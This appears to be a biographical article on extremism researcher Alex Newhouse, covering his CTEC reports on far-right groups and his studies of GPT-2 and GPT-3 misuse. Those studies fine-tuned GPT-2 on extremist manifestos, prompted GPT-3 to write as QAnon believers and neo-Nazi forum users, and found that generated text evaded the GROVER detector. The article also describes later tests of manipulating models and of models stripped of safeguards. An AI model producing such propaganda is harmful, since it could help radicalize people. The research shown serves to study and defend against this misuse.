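# Alex Newhouse: Career and Research on Extremism and Language Models

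## Education and first years at CTEC, 2013–2021

Alex Newhouse is an American researcher who studies extremist movements through their members' online posts, slang, and lists of accounts they follow. He helped launch the Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism (CTEC), a research centre in Monterey, California, and later became its deputy director. He studies radicalization, the process by which a person becomes increasingly committed to violent extremism, and much of his evidence is propaganda. He was therefore well placed to ask in 2019 whether a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict, and so generate, text, could write propaganda too.

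### Education

Newhouse graduated from Middlebury College in Vermont in May 2017 with a bachelor's degree in political science and English literature and a minor in Russian. He then completed a master's degree in nonproliferation and terrorism studies in December 2018 at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies at Monterey, a graduate school of the college. His published curriculum vitae also lists a master's degree in analytics from the Georgia Institute of Technology, with courses in programming, machine learning and deep learning. He took the degree remotely and finished it in autumn 2021, a year after his study of GPT-3.

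He had handled data for other people's research long before that. At Middlebury he worked under Orion Lewis on foreign intervention in civil wars and on the "CNN effect", the idea that news coverage pushes governments to intervene. From February to August 2018 he was lead data analyst on a project of the Middlebury Institute and the Naval Postgraduate School that processed and analysed the Islamic State's own documents under Craig Whiteside's supervision. This is the earliest work on Newhouse's list that used a violent movement's writing as data, as most of his work at CTEC did. Also in 2018, he assisted Philip Murphy at the institute's META Lab. He specialised in financial crime during his master's degree, which explains why his first CTEC report is about money. He interned at the games site GameSpot, in Uber's crisis management team and in fraud monitoring for Sony's PlayStation Network.

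### The founding of CTEC

CTEC was founded in 2018, succeeding the institute's Monterey Terrorism Research and Education Program. The centre studies terrorism and other forms of extremism for companies, governments and international bodies, and it draws on faculty and students from the degree programme that Newhouse was then finishing. He took part in the launch in autumn 2018, his last term, as a graduate research assistant to Jason Blazakis, and built the first CTEC project funded by a technology company.

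From 2008 to 2018, Blazakis directed the State Department's office for counterterrorism finance and designations, which works against terrorist funding and prepares the official listing of groups and individuals as terrorists. He then became a professor of practice at the Middlebury Institute and director of CTEC, a post he still held in May 2022. Talking Points Memo, a news site that published his commentary in 2019 and 2020, also lists him as a senior fellow at the Soufan Center, a security research organisation. In one article for the site, he urged the US tax authority to strip hate groups of their nonprofit status, a proposal close to the subject of Newhouse's first report.

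Kris McGuffie was Newhouse's other main partner in the language-model work. McGuffie tested GPT-2 with him and Blazakis, and CTEC lists McGuffie as first author of the paper on GPT-3.

Newhouse was CTEC's data analyst and research lead from January 2019 until April 2021, when he became deputy director. He built a system for tracking hate and violence on social video platforms and led work on a glossary of far-right terms, slang and images. He also raised money for CTEC by finding clients in the technology industry, whose content moderation CTEC's researchers judged in public. Through 2019 he held a second job as a data governance analyst at Sony Interactive Entertainment, the PlayStation business, where he managed data sharing and worked with privacy lawyers. In January 2021 he taught a course he had designed on online extremism at Middlebury College.

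### White supremacist crowdfunding

*From Classifieds to Crypto* (Newhouse, 2019) compares the fundraising of the groups behind the Charlottesville rally of August 2017 with that of their twentieth-century predecessors. The Liberty Lobby, an antisemitic political group, took in about $1 million a year from its members in the 1970s and also courted rich conservatives. The Order, a small violent group of the 1980s, counterfeited money and robbed armoured cars. The Ku Klux Klan of the 1920s sold memberships and robes. Following the economists Roland Fryer and Steven Levitt, Newhouse treats it as a multi-level marketing business.

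The newer groups asked strangers for money online. Lauren Southern, a Canadian activist, received more than $5,000 a month from almost 700 donors on Patreon, a site where supporters pay a creator regularly. Organisers of the Charlottesville rally collected money through PayPal. This money was easy to raise, but a few companies could stop it. Patreon banned Southern in 2017. After the rally, PayPal removed the accounts that the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights organisation, had identified. When far-right activists tried a substitute called Hatreon, Visa suspended the site's payments and it effectively closed. Many groups then asked for bitcoin, and some went back to cheques in the post.

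Newhouse relied on press reports, archived web pages and public figures on Patreon donations for the period before the bans. He had better data on bitcoin, because its ledger is public and the Southern Poverty Law Center had compiled a list of wallet addresses. Anyone who knows a wallet's address can add up what it receives. The Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi website, had at least five bitcoins at the end of September 2018 and sold them for $33,000, while the militarised groups received much less.

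This evidence is stronger for the groups' dependence on payment companies than for the scale of their fundraising. Newhouse's figures do not support his conclusion that the new groups raised more money with less effort than the old ones. Southern's Patreon income works out to well over $60,000 a year, compared with the Liberty Lobby's $1 million and the Klan's several million at its peak. He gives no total for the movement, and he leaves open whether some groups had already found covert sources of income. The report seems to have begun as coursework, since its latest sources are from October 2018 and a leftover bookmark in the published file labels it a midterm essay.

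### The 2020 briefs

In spring 2020 Newhouse turned to the false claims that far-right groups were spreading about the pandemic. He and Mike Donnelly traced the audience of *Out of Shadows*, a film alleging abuse and manipulation by political elites and the media. CTEC reported that the film spread mostly through followers of QAnon, the belief that a satanic cabal of powerful people traffics children. Several of the most important accounts in the Twitter discussion also scored high on a measure of automated behaviour, so bots were probably involved.

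Later in April he and Sean Kitson followed several Twitter accounts belonging to members of the Oath Keepers, a far-right militia. According to CTEC, these users rallied around the claim that compulsory vaccines were part of a plot to control the population. They borrowed hashtags from QAnon and promoted the "Reopen America" protests against lockdowns.

*The Weaponization of Conspiracy Theories* (Blazakis, Kriner and colleagues, 2022) later explained why a counterterrorism centre should study vaccine rumours. A conspiracy theory gives an anxious person a simple explanation and a community of people who share it. The community then defines itself against a hidden enemy and describes the present as a crisis that only its members understand, until some of them feel obliged to act. On this account, a false story about a vaccine matters more because it gives the community an enemy than because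 of its medical content.

The brief on the Proud Boys, an all-male neo-fascist group with a record of street violence, shows Newhouse's method in the most detail. Newhouse, Arlett and McClintock (2020), in *Proud Boys Amplify Anti-Vax and Coronavirus Disinformation Following Support for Anti-Quarantine Protests*, began with 14 Twitter accounts whose owners declared their membership in a profile or by using the group's hashtag. They downloaded more than 11,000 posts and searched them for a few themes, including claims that the virus was a hoax, that someone had planned it, and that Bill Gates was behind it. Stories about Gates were widespread. Many of the accounts also used lockdown rules to stir up anger at politicians, and a search for terms such as "civil war" found many examples.

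The three researchers then mapped the accounts that these 14 users followed, a simple form of social network analysis, which studies a group through the links between its members. Besides Donald Trump, most of the 14 followed commentators such as Candace Owens and Dan Bongino, who had played down the pandemic. Newhouse and colleagues thought this had "likely contributed" to the group's own beliefs. But people also follow commentators they already agree with, so the map doesn't show whether this influence occurred. The sample may also be unrepresentative, because Twitter had banned the group in 2018 and these accounts still advertised their membership two years later. On Facebook the team found only two major profiles, but public channels on the messaging app Telegram had thousands of followers, so much of the audience had moved after the bans rather than dispersed.

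Within weeks, the protests over the police killing of George Floyd gave Newhouse a harder case, the Boogaloo movement. This loose collection of armed, anti-government activists expected a second American civil war, and some of them came to Minneapolis in Hawaiian shirts to support the protesters. In *The Boogaloo Movement Wants to Be Seen as Anti-Racist*, Newhouse and Gunesch asked whether that support could last. They read the movement's Facebook pages day by day and searched the archives of 4chan, an anonymous message board. The word "boogaloo", as a name for a coming war, had appeared at nearly the same time on 4chan's firearms board and its racist politics board, which shared many users.

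The Facebook pages showed this division. When the administrators of one large page announced on 11 May that they would not welcome Nazis, most followers approved, but many accused them of posturing. Others objected when the administrators welcomed gay and transgender people. On Telegram, white supremacist accelerationists, who want to hasten the collapse of society, ran openly neo-Nazi channels that promoted a racial version of the same war. They saw the protests as a possible start to it. Newhouse and Gunesch concluded that left-wing protesters would keep distrusting the movement as long as such people shared its name. One page carried a boast that 16 supporters were at the Minneapolis protest on 26 May. Newhouse and Gunesch judged that a few had come, probably fewer than 16, and that none seemed to have attacked the police.

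Newhouse dates this report to May 2021 in his curriculum vitae, almost certainly a mistake for May 2020. He and Gunesch cover events only up to 29 May 2020 and describe the protests as still spreading. The Times of Israel's *Meet the violent US right-wing extremists* quoted the report during the protests, and Blazakis and colleagues also date CTEC's Boogaloo reports to 2020.

Newhouse and Gunesch soon followed up with *Boogaloo Movement Update*. By then, CTEC reported, authorities had arrested at least six supporters for plotting or committing violence. CTEC took the arrests as a sign that a few moderate page administrators could not undo two years of anti-government radicalization. The arrests show that the danger was real, but give little idea of how many supporters shared the intent. The GWU Program on Extremism's *The Boogaloo Movement* later quoted Newhouse's reasons for placing the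 movement on the far right, although its adherents often call themselves libertarians or anarchists.

### Parler and the attack on the Capitol

Newhouse wrote about the same concern, the mixing of mainstream and extreme users, for a general audience in *Right-wing users flock to Parler as social media giants rein in misinformation* (Newhouse, 2020). The Conversation published the article on 27 November 2020, and PBS republished it on 3 December. Parler, a social network, had doubled its membership to 10 million in November as larger platforms labelled or removed false claims about the presidential election. Newhouse reported that Parler's two rules prohibited crime and spam, but not hate speech. CTEC had monitored far-right communities there since March, using its glossary to recognise both coded and open terms. The researchers found both in frequent use, along with thousands of posts carrying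 QAnon hashtags.

Newhouse thought Parler stood out because white supremacists, QAnon believers and ordinary conservatives met in the same comment threads. Most users of Gab, an older rival, had already been extreme. His examples show that a conservative newcomer to Parler could easily run into extremist material, but not how many did or whether it changed anyone's mind. He also warned that Parler's users might commit violence, as a Gab user had in the 2018 Pittsburgh synagogue shooting.

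Less than six weeks later, on 6 January 2021, supporters of Donald Trump stormed the US Capitol. Amazon stopped hosting Parler on 11 January, and Newhouse published a revised version of the article in The Conversation, titled *Big Tech's rejection of Parler shuts down a site*. He now wrote that the site's tolerance of hate and its ties to violent movements had enabled extremists to rally people to Washington. The article drew 241,000 views by his own count.

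His other article that month, *Far-right activists on social media telegraphed violence weeks in advance*, in The Conversation, is based on posts from mid-December to 5 January. He found thousands that described the planned protests as a coming revolution, and hundreds of Parler users who expected or wanted a physical battle or civil war. Explicit talk of storming the Capitol was infrequent. Newhouse had "no doubt" that the organisers meant to force Congress to overturn the election, but he acknowledged that they may not have planned the storming itself.

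He argued that nobody who followed these communities should have been surprised, and that police and intelligence services should learn from the failure. The posts were available to read, but they may not have amounted to a usable warning. Newhouse chose which period to examine after the attack had happened, and he notes that right-wing activists had routinely organised in the open and voiced a desire for violent confrontation. A police analyst in December would have needed to know how often such talk had not led to violence, and the article does not compare this case with earlier rallies.

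## Testing GPT-2 and GPT-3 for extremist misuse, 2019–2020

In 2019, while Newhouse still had his second job at Sony, the American AI company OpenAI was deciding how much of its new language model, GPT-2, to make public. GPT-2 could continue almost any opening passage in coherent paragraphs. OpenAI built it in four sizes, measured in parameters, the values that training adjusts. In February, it released the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, but held back the larger ones because it feared that people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media.

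### The staged release of GPT-2

Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that the delays gave OpenAI time to study each model's risks before releasing a larger one, and gave the public time to become warier of what it read. OpenAI could not expect to keep the technology to itself for long, since by August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

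OpenAI had outside researchers do part of the risk analysis, giving four organisations access to its larger models for non-commercial research. Cornell University studied whether people believed the model's news stories, the University of Oregon looked for bias, the University of Texas at Austin tested whether statistical methods could detect the model's text, and CTEC studied how terrorists and extremists might misuse the model. OpenAI was already watching forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns, but it lacked the specialists to counter the most capable hostile groups. Solaiman and colleagues present the work with CTEC and Cornell as part of the company's response to those groups. CTEC argued that extremists are among the earliest adopters of new information technology because they depend on spreading their ideas.

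### Four fine-tuned models

Newhouse, Blazakis and McGuffie reported their results in *The Industrialization of Terrorist Propaganda* in October 2019, and OpenAI reprinted the study the next month as an appendix to its release report. The researchers expected extremists to be more interested in flooding comment threads and forums with their own view of the news than in inventing stories. For that, a group would want a model with a fixed ideology, which it could get by fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a smaller set of texts so that its output resembles them.

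The three researchers assembled four such sets. The white supremacist set contained the manifestos of five far-right attackers, including Anders Breivik and Dylann Roof, and the jihadist set contained translated speeches by Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, then leader of the Islamic State. The anarchist set contained a book and 22 issues of a radical environmentalist magazine. Recent Marxist-Leninist writing by non-state groups was scarce, so the researchers relied mainly on older works by Lenin, Mao Zedong and others. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 on each set and generated about 50 passages from each copy. They built up each passage in several steps to see whether the model kept to its theme.

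The researchers read the passages and found that most matched the ideology of the source texts. They also wanted a numerical measure, but an "ideology score" is hard to define, so they measured vocabulary instead. Their first measure, tf-idf, multiplies how often a word occurs in one document by a factor that shrinks as more documents contain the word, so words typical of one ideology score high. The top ten words for each fine-tuned model fitted its ideology, while those for the original GPT-2 covered a wide range of subjects.

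The second measure was topic modelling, in which a program groups documents by the words that tend to occur together. When the researchers used one program to sort the passages into four topics, the ideologies formed visible clusters. A second program separated them less well. One of its topics was clearly Marxist and another clearly jihadist, but a third consisted mostly of everyday words such as "say", "time" and "make", and the fourth combined "European" and "nation" with "anarchist". Newhouse, Blazakis and McGuffie acknowledged that right-wing extremism did not stand out as a topic.

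These measures show that the models picked up the words of an ideology, but they are weaker evidence that the models picked up its arguments. Some published samples suggest that they did not always do so. In one, the white supremacist model attacked Christianity for several lines before it returned to attacking Islam. The researchers thought it had learned from a part of Breivik's manifesto that sets out criticisms of Christianity in order to refute them. One anarchist sample reads like a newspaper column on income inequality, with garbled statistics. A propagandist could discard such passages and still save time.

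### The GROVER test and OpenAI's decision

CTEC also tested whether existing software could detect the passages, using GROVER, a model that researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had built to write and recognise fake news. CTEC did not first give GROVER any examples from the fine-tuned models. In this small test, GROVER was much worse at detecting text from the fine-tuned models than text from the original GPT-2. It classified most of the fine-tuned models' passages as human writing, but almost never classified human writing as machine-generated.

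This second result is why a poor detector could still be useful. Suppose a detector flags 2% of text written by a language model and wrongly flags 0.1% of human text. Out of 1,000 messages, it will flag about 20 from a network that posts synthetic text and about one from a network of people writing their own. An analyst who sees 20 flags has good reason to investigate, even though the detector missed 980 messages. But if the detector wrongly flags 1% of human text, it will flag about ten messages from the human network, and 20 flags will be much weaker evidence. A small test can hardly distinguish these two error rates, so CTEC's argument was sound in principle but needed a much larger sample of human writing.

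OpenAI also found that one of its simpler detectors became less accurate when its researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews. Its best detector recognised text from the full model about 95% of the time. OpenAI considered this too low to rely on a detector alone, and recommended combining detectors with human judgment and metadata, such as the timing of posts and the links between accounts.

In November 2019 OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model. Its announcement included CTEC's finding that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda, and the argument that a few detections of generated text could justify suspicion. OpenAI had several other reasons for going ahead. Readers in Cornell's survey rated the credibility of the full model's news stories at 6.91 out of 10, slightly above the 6.72 for the version already public. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", and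 the people it had seen discussing misuse seemed to know little about machine learning. It admitted that it could not see all activity, especially that of governments and sophisticated criminals.

CTEC's study could not settle whether to release the full model. Newhouse, Blazakis and McGuffie showed that fine-tuning worked, but they did not compare GPT-2's four sizes, so they could not estimate how much danger the largest one added. Solaiman and colleagues also credit CTEC with confirming that fine-tuning on narrower texts makes GPT-2's output seem more human, but the printed study contains only the test with GROVER and none with human readers.

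### Few-shot prompting and GPT-3

In March 2020, McGuffie and Newhouse gave a lecture at Middlebury College called "The Language of Terror". According to *Middlebury alums talk online extremism* in The Middlebury Campus, the student newspaper, they disputed the idea that extremists act as lone wolves and argued that online communities sometimes inspire attacks. McGuffie analyzed a conspiratorial tweet to show how it flattered readers by promising hidden knowledge. She called for new policy but thought social norms mattered more. One student left convinced that machine learning needed regulation.

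McGuffie and Newhouse kept the emphasis on communities in their next study, *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (2020), which tested GPT-2's successor. OpenAI did not publish GPT-3 but let approved users send requests to a copy on its own servers, and the two researchers gained access through its academic programme. They found that GPT-3 eliminated most of the work GPT-2 had required. To fine-tune GPT-2, they had needed a large collection of manifestos and 10–12 hours on a modest rented machine, chosen to match the means of a group without a state sponsor. The resulting text always sounded like a manifesto, and it was hard to turn a white supremacist model into an Islamist one. GPT-3 needed only few-shot prompting, in which the user includes a few examples in the request and does no further training. The user could change the ideology or format by changing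 the examples.

The two researchers first asked GPT-3 factual questions about the QAnon conspiracy theory, the neo-Nazi Atomwaffen Division and the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force. Its answers were neutral in tone. After they gave it a few slanted examples, it answered the same questions about QAnon as a believer would. They also had it imitate discussions on Iron March, a neo-Nazi forum that closed in 2017, write antisemitic comments in Russian from English descriptions, and compose manifestos for several ideologies. The Russian was less grammatical than the English but still understandable. The forum threads concerned them most, because the model could write as several participants who disagreed on details but shared an ideology.

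McGuffie and Newhouse took every published example from the first or second attempt at a prompt, to avoid showing only the best results. This rule does not show how many prompts they tried, and they give no success rate. They also seem to have checked facts loosely. They describe the answers about the Wagner Group as generally correct, but in one of them GPT-3 wrongly described the group's commander, Dmitry Utkin, as a member of the Russian parliament.

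To judge the danger of such text, they drew four characteristics from research on radicalization:

- It helps to create a strong group identity, with several viewpoints inside a narrow ideological range.
- It imitates real engagement in what appears to be a large movement, even if the movement is small.
- It supports anonymity, which encourages people to take part more often and makes synthetic posts harder to recognise.
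- It regularly conveys knowledge and stories that influence how people think, feel and behave.

Under this framework, a fake forum might be more dangerous than a fake manifesto, because a lonely visitor could find what looks like a busy community and never learn that one person was running it. But McGuffie and Newhouse did not score their examples against the four characteristics, and anonymity depends more on the forum than on the text. They acknowledged that researchers still disagreed about how much the internet contributes to terrorism, and that much of the evidence came from case studies.

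They considered OpenAI's safeguards strong. They worried most that someone else would build a similar model without safeguards, and thought extremists would probably succeed in using it with little experimentation. They wanted developers to impose consistent restrictions and supply detection tools with their models. They also asked platforms to filter synthetic text and favour verified sources. They wanted governments and civil society to teach the public about synthetic text, and campaigners to press for responsible use, as campaigners had done with facial recognition.

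### Reception and the missing readers

Newhouse announced the report on Twitter on 9 September 2020, a week before the date on the published paper. Press coverage focused most on GPT-3's imitation of a QAnon believer. Gizmodo Australia (2020) led with it and described GPT-3 as having been trained on conspiracy material, although few-shot prompting involves no training. The outlet also quoted Newhouse's call for "better norms, education, and policy" before synthetic text became widespread.

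Stéphane Baele, a researcher of political violence, discussed the report more carefully in a guide for CREST, a British research centre on security threats, which republished it in March 2023. He called the report a much-needed first exploration and wrote that no other existing work had seriously considered extremist propaganda. His account contains some mistakes. He wrote that McGuffie and Newhouse had prompted GPT-2, but they had prompted GPT-3. He also wrote that nobody had evaluated fine-tuning, but Newhouse, Blazakis and McGuffie had done so in 2019. He described the report as "commissioned" by OpenAI, but McGuffie and Newhouse credit only the company's academic access programme, which gave them access to the model.

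Baele was right that neither CTEC study tested whether synthetic text would convince people familiar with real extremist writing, which was the more important gap. In 2019 Newhouse, Blazakis and McGuffie planned a survey in which experts and lay readers would try to tell real extremist passages from synthetic ones. In September 2020 McGuffie and Newhouse were still recommending a survey as future work.

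Baele, Naserian and Katz (2024) ran a similar test in *Is AI-Generated Extremism Credible?* They fine-tuned a model, had people correct some of its output, and showed the results to academics who had published research on the language of the Islamic State or of incels, an online subculture of men hostile to women. When the academics did not know that any of the texts were synthetic, they attributed the fake Islamic State paragraphs to the group in 87% of their judgments, compared with 86% for genuine paragraphs. When they knew that some texts were fake, they were only slightly better than chance at telling them from genuine ones.

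This is much stronger evidence of plausibility than CTEC had. It also shows how much human work was still needed at the time. The model produced a lot of obvious junk, and someone who knew the jargon had to make small corrections to most of the usable passages and more to longer texts. The experts judged where a paragraph came from, which doesn't measure how persuasive it was, since a reader can recognize a text as Islamic State propaganda and be repelled by it.

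For a synthetic text to radicalize someone, it has to reach a susceptible person, hold their attention against competing material online, and have an effect that the already plentiful extremist propaganda would not have had. Better evidence on persuasion comes from a different field. PsyPost's *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* describes an experiment in which 880 American adults read articles about the invasion of Ukraine from a propaganda site, published either before or after the site began using AI. The two groups agreed with the articles to a similar degree and found the site about equally credible. AI had let the site cover nearly twice the range of topics while remaining about as persuasive. If the same is true of extremist propaganda, the danger is in its quantity, as CTEC had suggested in 2019. But agreeing with a news article is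 very different from committing to violence, which the experiment did not measure.

### The copycat warning since 2020

McGuffie and Newhouse correctly predicted that other developers would release comparable models outside OpenAI's control. Several companies now publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of such a model cannot see how people use it or take it back. The largest models still need expensive hardware, as GPT-3 did, but many smaller ones run on a personal computer.

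Most of these models come with safeguards, but their quality varies. Swindle (2025), in *Neo-Nazis Deploy AI Apps as New Creative Weapons Against Jews*, reported that the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that monitors antisemitism, published a test of 17 models in December 2025. The ADL's *The Safety Divide* concluded that users could easily manipulate open models into producing antisemitic and dangerous material. According to Jewish News' *ADL says bots can be tricked into antisemitism*, the open models scored between 57 and 84 out of 100 for how well they resisted. Company-controlled models did not always resist better. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 94, but its newer GPT-5 scored only 75, below the best open model.

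*Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) reports a test of 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, by Tech Against Terrorism, which Hadley directs. About a third of the responses gave real help with preparing terrorist activity, beyond what an ordinary search would provide. One open-weight model, Falcon3, was among the safest. But two models whose safeguards outsiders had deliberately removed complied with 89% and 100% of the requests, and anyone could download them. These two models are close to the unregulated copycat that McGuffie and Newhouse had in mind, although the test focused more on help with attacks than on writing propaganda.

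Hadley's organisation has also recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which someone used AI for operational help. The attacks are linked to more than 70 deaths, though the count does not show how many of those deaths would have happened without AI. Neither CTEC study tested this kind of misuse.

Extremists have adopted AI for propaganda too, but not quite as CTEC expected. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, date the first experiments by Islamic State supporters to about 2023. The supporters generated images, chants and imitation news bulletins, and used chatbots to translate. In 2024 they argued about whether their religion allowed the use of AI, and some blurred the face of an AI-generated newsreader to avoid depicting a living being. In June 2025 the magazine of the group's Afghan branch declared the use of AI a religious duty, then withdrew the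 declaration as a mistake. A detection program classified one passage of the magazine's advice on AI as entirely AI-generated. By April 2026 some supporters were recommending open models to each other because no company could read their questions.

Broekaert and Clarke found little evidence that any of this had expanded the Islamic State's audience, brought in more recruits or led more people to violence. They caution that even a few new supporters could have lethal consequences.

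## Deputy director of CTEC and consultant to the January 6 committee, 2021–2023

Newhouse was CTEC's deputy director from April 2021 until May 2023, according to his curriculum vitae. A biography on the website of the Eradicate Hate Global Summit, a conference in Pittsburgh, dates the appointment to 2020.

The curriculum vitae is also the only source for most of his duties. According to it, he oversaw research, operations and development, hired and managed staff, and supervised CTEC's dealings with companies, government agencies and universities. He built up its data science work, including tools that used machine learning and social network analysis. Between 2019 and 2023 he managed 30 student research assistants. He also supervised independent projects by 15 undergraduate interns and four graduate fellows, on subjects such as the French far right on Telegram and the effect of AI on domestic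 counterterrorism. In a short talk at Middlebury, *Open-Source Intelligence and Operational Security for Researching the Far Right*, Newhouse argued that anyone who learns to collect data on extremists should also learn to protect themselves.

Other sources confirm some of the outside work. According to the Middlebury Institute, CTEC had grown to a team of 10 by September 2022, when Meta announced it as a research partner at a White House summit on hate-motivated violence. CTEC also gave multilingual research support to Spectrum Labs, a company building AI products to improve online spaces. The company Logically, which tackles disinformation, funded a two-year project to combine posts from platforms such as Telegram and YouTube with leaked data from extremist groups and forums. The Middlebury Institute named Newhouse as the project's principal investigator, but he lists himself as co-investigator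 on his website.

### Advice to the platforms

In 2022 Newhouse told Seven Days, a Vermont newspaper, that his interest in extremism came from his internships at GameSpot, where he saw female colleagues become targets of Gamergate, a misogynist harassment campaign with links to the far right. Technology companies could hire a few specialists, he said, but CTEC's researchers spent their days reading extremist material and could explain how it was changing. He gave the example of the QAnon story about elite families who eat children, which repackages an antisemitic legend about 700 years old. He said a moderator at Google or Facebook probably wouldn't know that history, so CTEC did a lot of training.

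He thought the companies had become much more aware of far-right extremism but were slow to react because they still held themselves to a strict reading of the First Amendment, which restricts the government, not private firms. He called the question of whether bans work "still fairly open", though he was sure that influencers suffer when they lose a large audience. The interview gives no example of a company changing a rule on CTEC's advice, so it is better evidence of what the centre offered than of what it achieved.

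### The Threat Is the Network

In June 2021 the journal CTC Sentinel published Newhouse's article *The Threat Is the Network*, about neo-fascist accelerationism. Accelerationists try to destroy a political system by exploiting its internal conflicts, and they can hold very different ideologies. Neo-fascist accelerationists belong to the violent far right and seek to hasten the collapse of society so they can build a fascist, all-white state.

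The best-known group in this current was the Atomwaffen Division, an American neo-Nazi organisation founded in 2015, several of whose members faced murder charges. Newhouse argued that it had never been at the top of a hierarchy, and later described it as one node in a larger network built on fluid membership, frequent communication and a shared goal of social destruction. Many researchers and reporters treated it as the parent of similar groups around the world, which implied that breaking it up would badly weaken the others.

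Newhouse began with Atomwaffen's origins on Iron March, the forum whose discussions he and McGuffie had asked GPT-3 to imitate. He analysed the forum's entire database, which anonymous activists had published in 2019. The British group National Action had formed on the forum before Atomwaffen did. Some of Atomwaffen's first slogans and designs came from users who seem never to have been active in the group. Later groups used the same fonts and skull masks, and observers therefore took them to be part of Atomwaffen. Newhouse argued that the groups had all inherited their style from the forum, so the resemblance didn't show that one of them commanded the others.

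His best evidence on membership concerns the Feuerkrieg Division, which a 13-year-old Estonian boy founded in late 2018. In leaked chats the boy lashed out at members who proposed a merger with Atomwaffen, and complained when journalists called his group Atomwaffen's Baltic cell. In 2019 he rejected an American member's offer to absorb the group. He forbade his followers to join other organisations, but they ignored him, and a man who belonged to both groups later took over Feuerkrieg. Feuerkrieg was therefore not a branch of Atomwaffen, but the two were not really separate either, because the same people moved between them.

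The Base, which began recruiting in 2018, made such movement a policy. Its founder welcomed members of other groups to what he presented as a network of survivalist training camps, and stayed in contact with many people in Atomwaffen. In Britain, members of the Sonnenkrieg Division used the same chat groups as Atomwaffen members, though Newhouse found little evidence that the two groups' leaders were linked.

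He then looked at what happened after arrests. Atomwaffen lost its founders in 2017, but it found a new leader and its reputation among neo-Nazis rose. After a second round of arrests largely ended its public activity in the United States, former members announced a successor in July 2020. Feuerkrieg declared itself disbanded in February 2020, and its members drifted into other groups. National Action split into several aliases after the British government banned it in 2016. Newhouse concluded that action against individuals and single groups was necessary but not sufficient, because members kept their contacts after a group dissolved. As a further reason, he told Seven Days that the people who produce propaganda are often the least violent members of these networks, and that American law protects much of what they say.

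The article makes a good case that Atomwaffen did not command the other groups, but it is less convincing on how well the network withstood arrests. Newhouse gives examples of shared members but doesn't count them, and he doesn't measure the links between groups as he had done with the Proud Boys' Twitter accounts. He estimates that the smaller groups had fewer than 10 members and the larger ones dozens, so a few very active people could account for much of the overlap. He also reports that arrests in early 2020 nearly destroyed The Base in its first form. A new name may show that some members are still in touch, but not that they are as dangerous as before. Newhouse doesn't explain in detail what action against a whole network would involve.

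Other researchers soon adopted the argument. Upchurch (2021), in *The Iron March Forum and the Evolution of the Skull Mask*, accepted that Atomwaffen was one node in a network and described the groups that grew out of Iron March as its backbone. Upchurch also explained how activists became terrorists, which Newhouse had mostly left aside. Violent initiation rituals, taken from the writings of the Order of Nine Angles, an occult movement, accustomed members to violence and made them feel part of an elite. A later CTEC profile applies the "one node" description to Atomwaffen and The Base but says it does not fit the Order of Nine Angles, whose tiny cells appear more erratically. GNET (2024), a research network on extremism and technology, recommended that platforms disrupt accelerationist communities as networks.

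### The 2022 reports on accelerationism

CTEC helped found the Accelerationism Research Consortium, where Matthew Kriner was managing director and Newhouse was director of technical research. The consortium used the broader term "militant accelerationism", which also covers people who are not neo-fascists. In May 2022, the consortium's *An Introduction to Militant Accelerationism* noted that researchers had no agreed definition of the term and proposed one that required them to study networks.

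That month an 18-year-old white man killed 10 people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, in an attack aimed at Black Americans. *Understanding Accelerationist Narratives* (Kriner, 2022), which Newhouse wrote with Kriner, Meghan Conroy and Jon Lewis, connected the attack to the "Great Replacement", a conspiracy theory about immigrants and other people of non-European descent. The article, which HSToday republished, presented militant accelerationism as a critical framework for understanding how the attacker had radicalized. After the mass shooting in Highland Park, Illinois, however, Newhouse told NPR that the gunman's motives did not appear to be political, and pointed to fringe online communities that had warped the man's sense of reality, according to the Middlebury Institute's *Highland Park Shooter Fits a Familiar Profile Says CTEC Expert Alex Newhouse*.

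The most detailed of the 2022 reports tested the network idea on new data. CTEC and Tech Against Terrorism (2022) followed neo-fascist accelerationists on Telegram from June 2021 to February 2022, downloading channels and chats almost daily. Newhouse and Kriner wrote the report with two other researchers. They added a group to the network if, for example, a group already in the network had promoted it. They identified 21 entities this way, many of which announced alliances with one another and urged their subscribers to follow their partners.

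CTEC and Tech Against Terrorism judged it likely that the network's creators had made it look larger than it was. A handful of administrators ran several channels at once, and several of the network's websites had at some point shared an internet address, which suggested a single operator. The two organizations still warned against dismissing the network, because police in Texas had stopped a planned attack on a Walmart by a suspected co-founder of one of the groups.

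The report also complicates Newhouse's 2021 argument, because removing groups one at a time seems to have worked better than that article would suggest. Most of the groups never returned after Telegram suspended them, and by early 2022 the network was largely dormant, partly because of the removals. The revived Feuerkrieg Division did return after repeated removals, under the same name and logo, and used eight channels in nine months. But the researchers could not see where the members of the removed groups went. They stayed out of any chat that required vetting and searched only in English, so some activity may have moved out of their view.

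### The January 6 investigation

From February to October 2022, Newhouse also worked for the House of Representatives committee that investigated the attack on the Capitol, which he had written about in a January 2021 article. The January 6th Committee's *Final Report* (2022) lists him among its contractors and consultants. He belonged to the "purple team", which studied extremism and social media. Conroy, an investigator on the team, told Hendrix (2023) in *Results of the January 6th Committee's Social Media Investigation* that she had brought him in after a gap opened in the committee's ability to analyse social media data.

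Conroy and Newhouse searched for posts that might have disappeared, measured how often certain themes came up, and traced stories from fringe sites to large platforms. One of their main subjects was Donald Trump's tweet of 19 December 2020, which called supporters to Washington for 6 January and promised it would be "wild". Newhouse told Hendrix that influencers on Facebook, YouTube and broadcast television repeated the call in more violent terms. Their audiences then turned it into talk of revenge and physically harming Democratic politicians.

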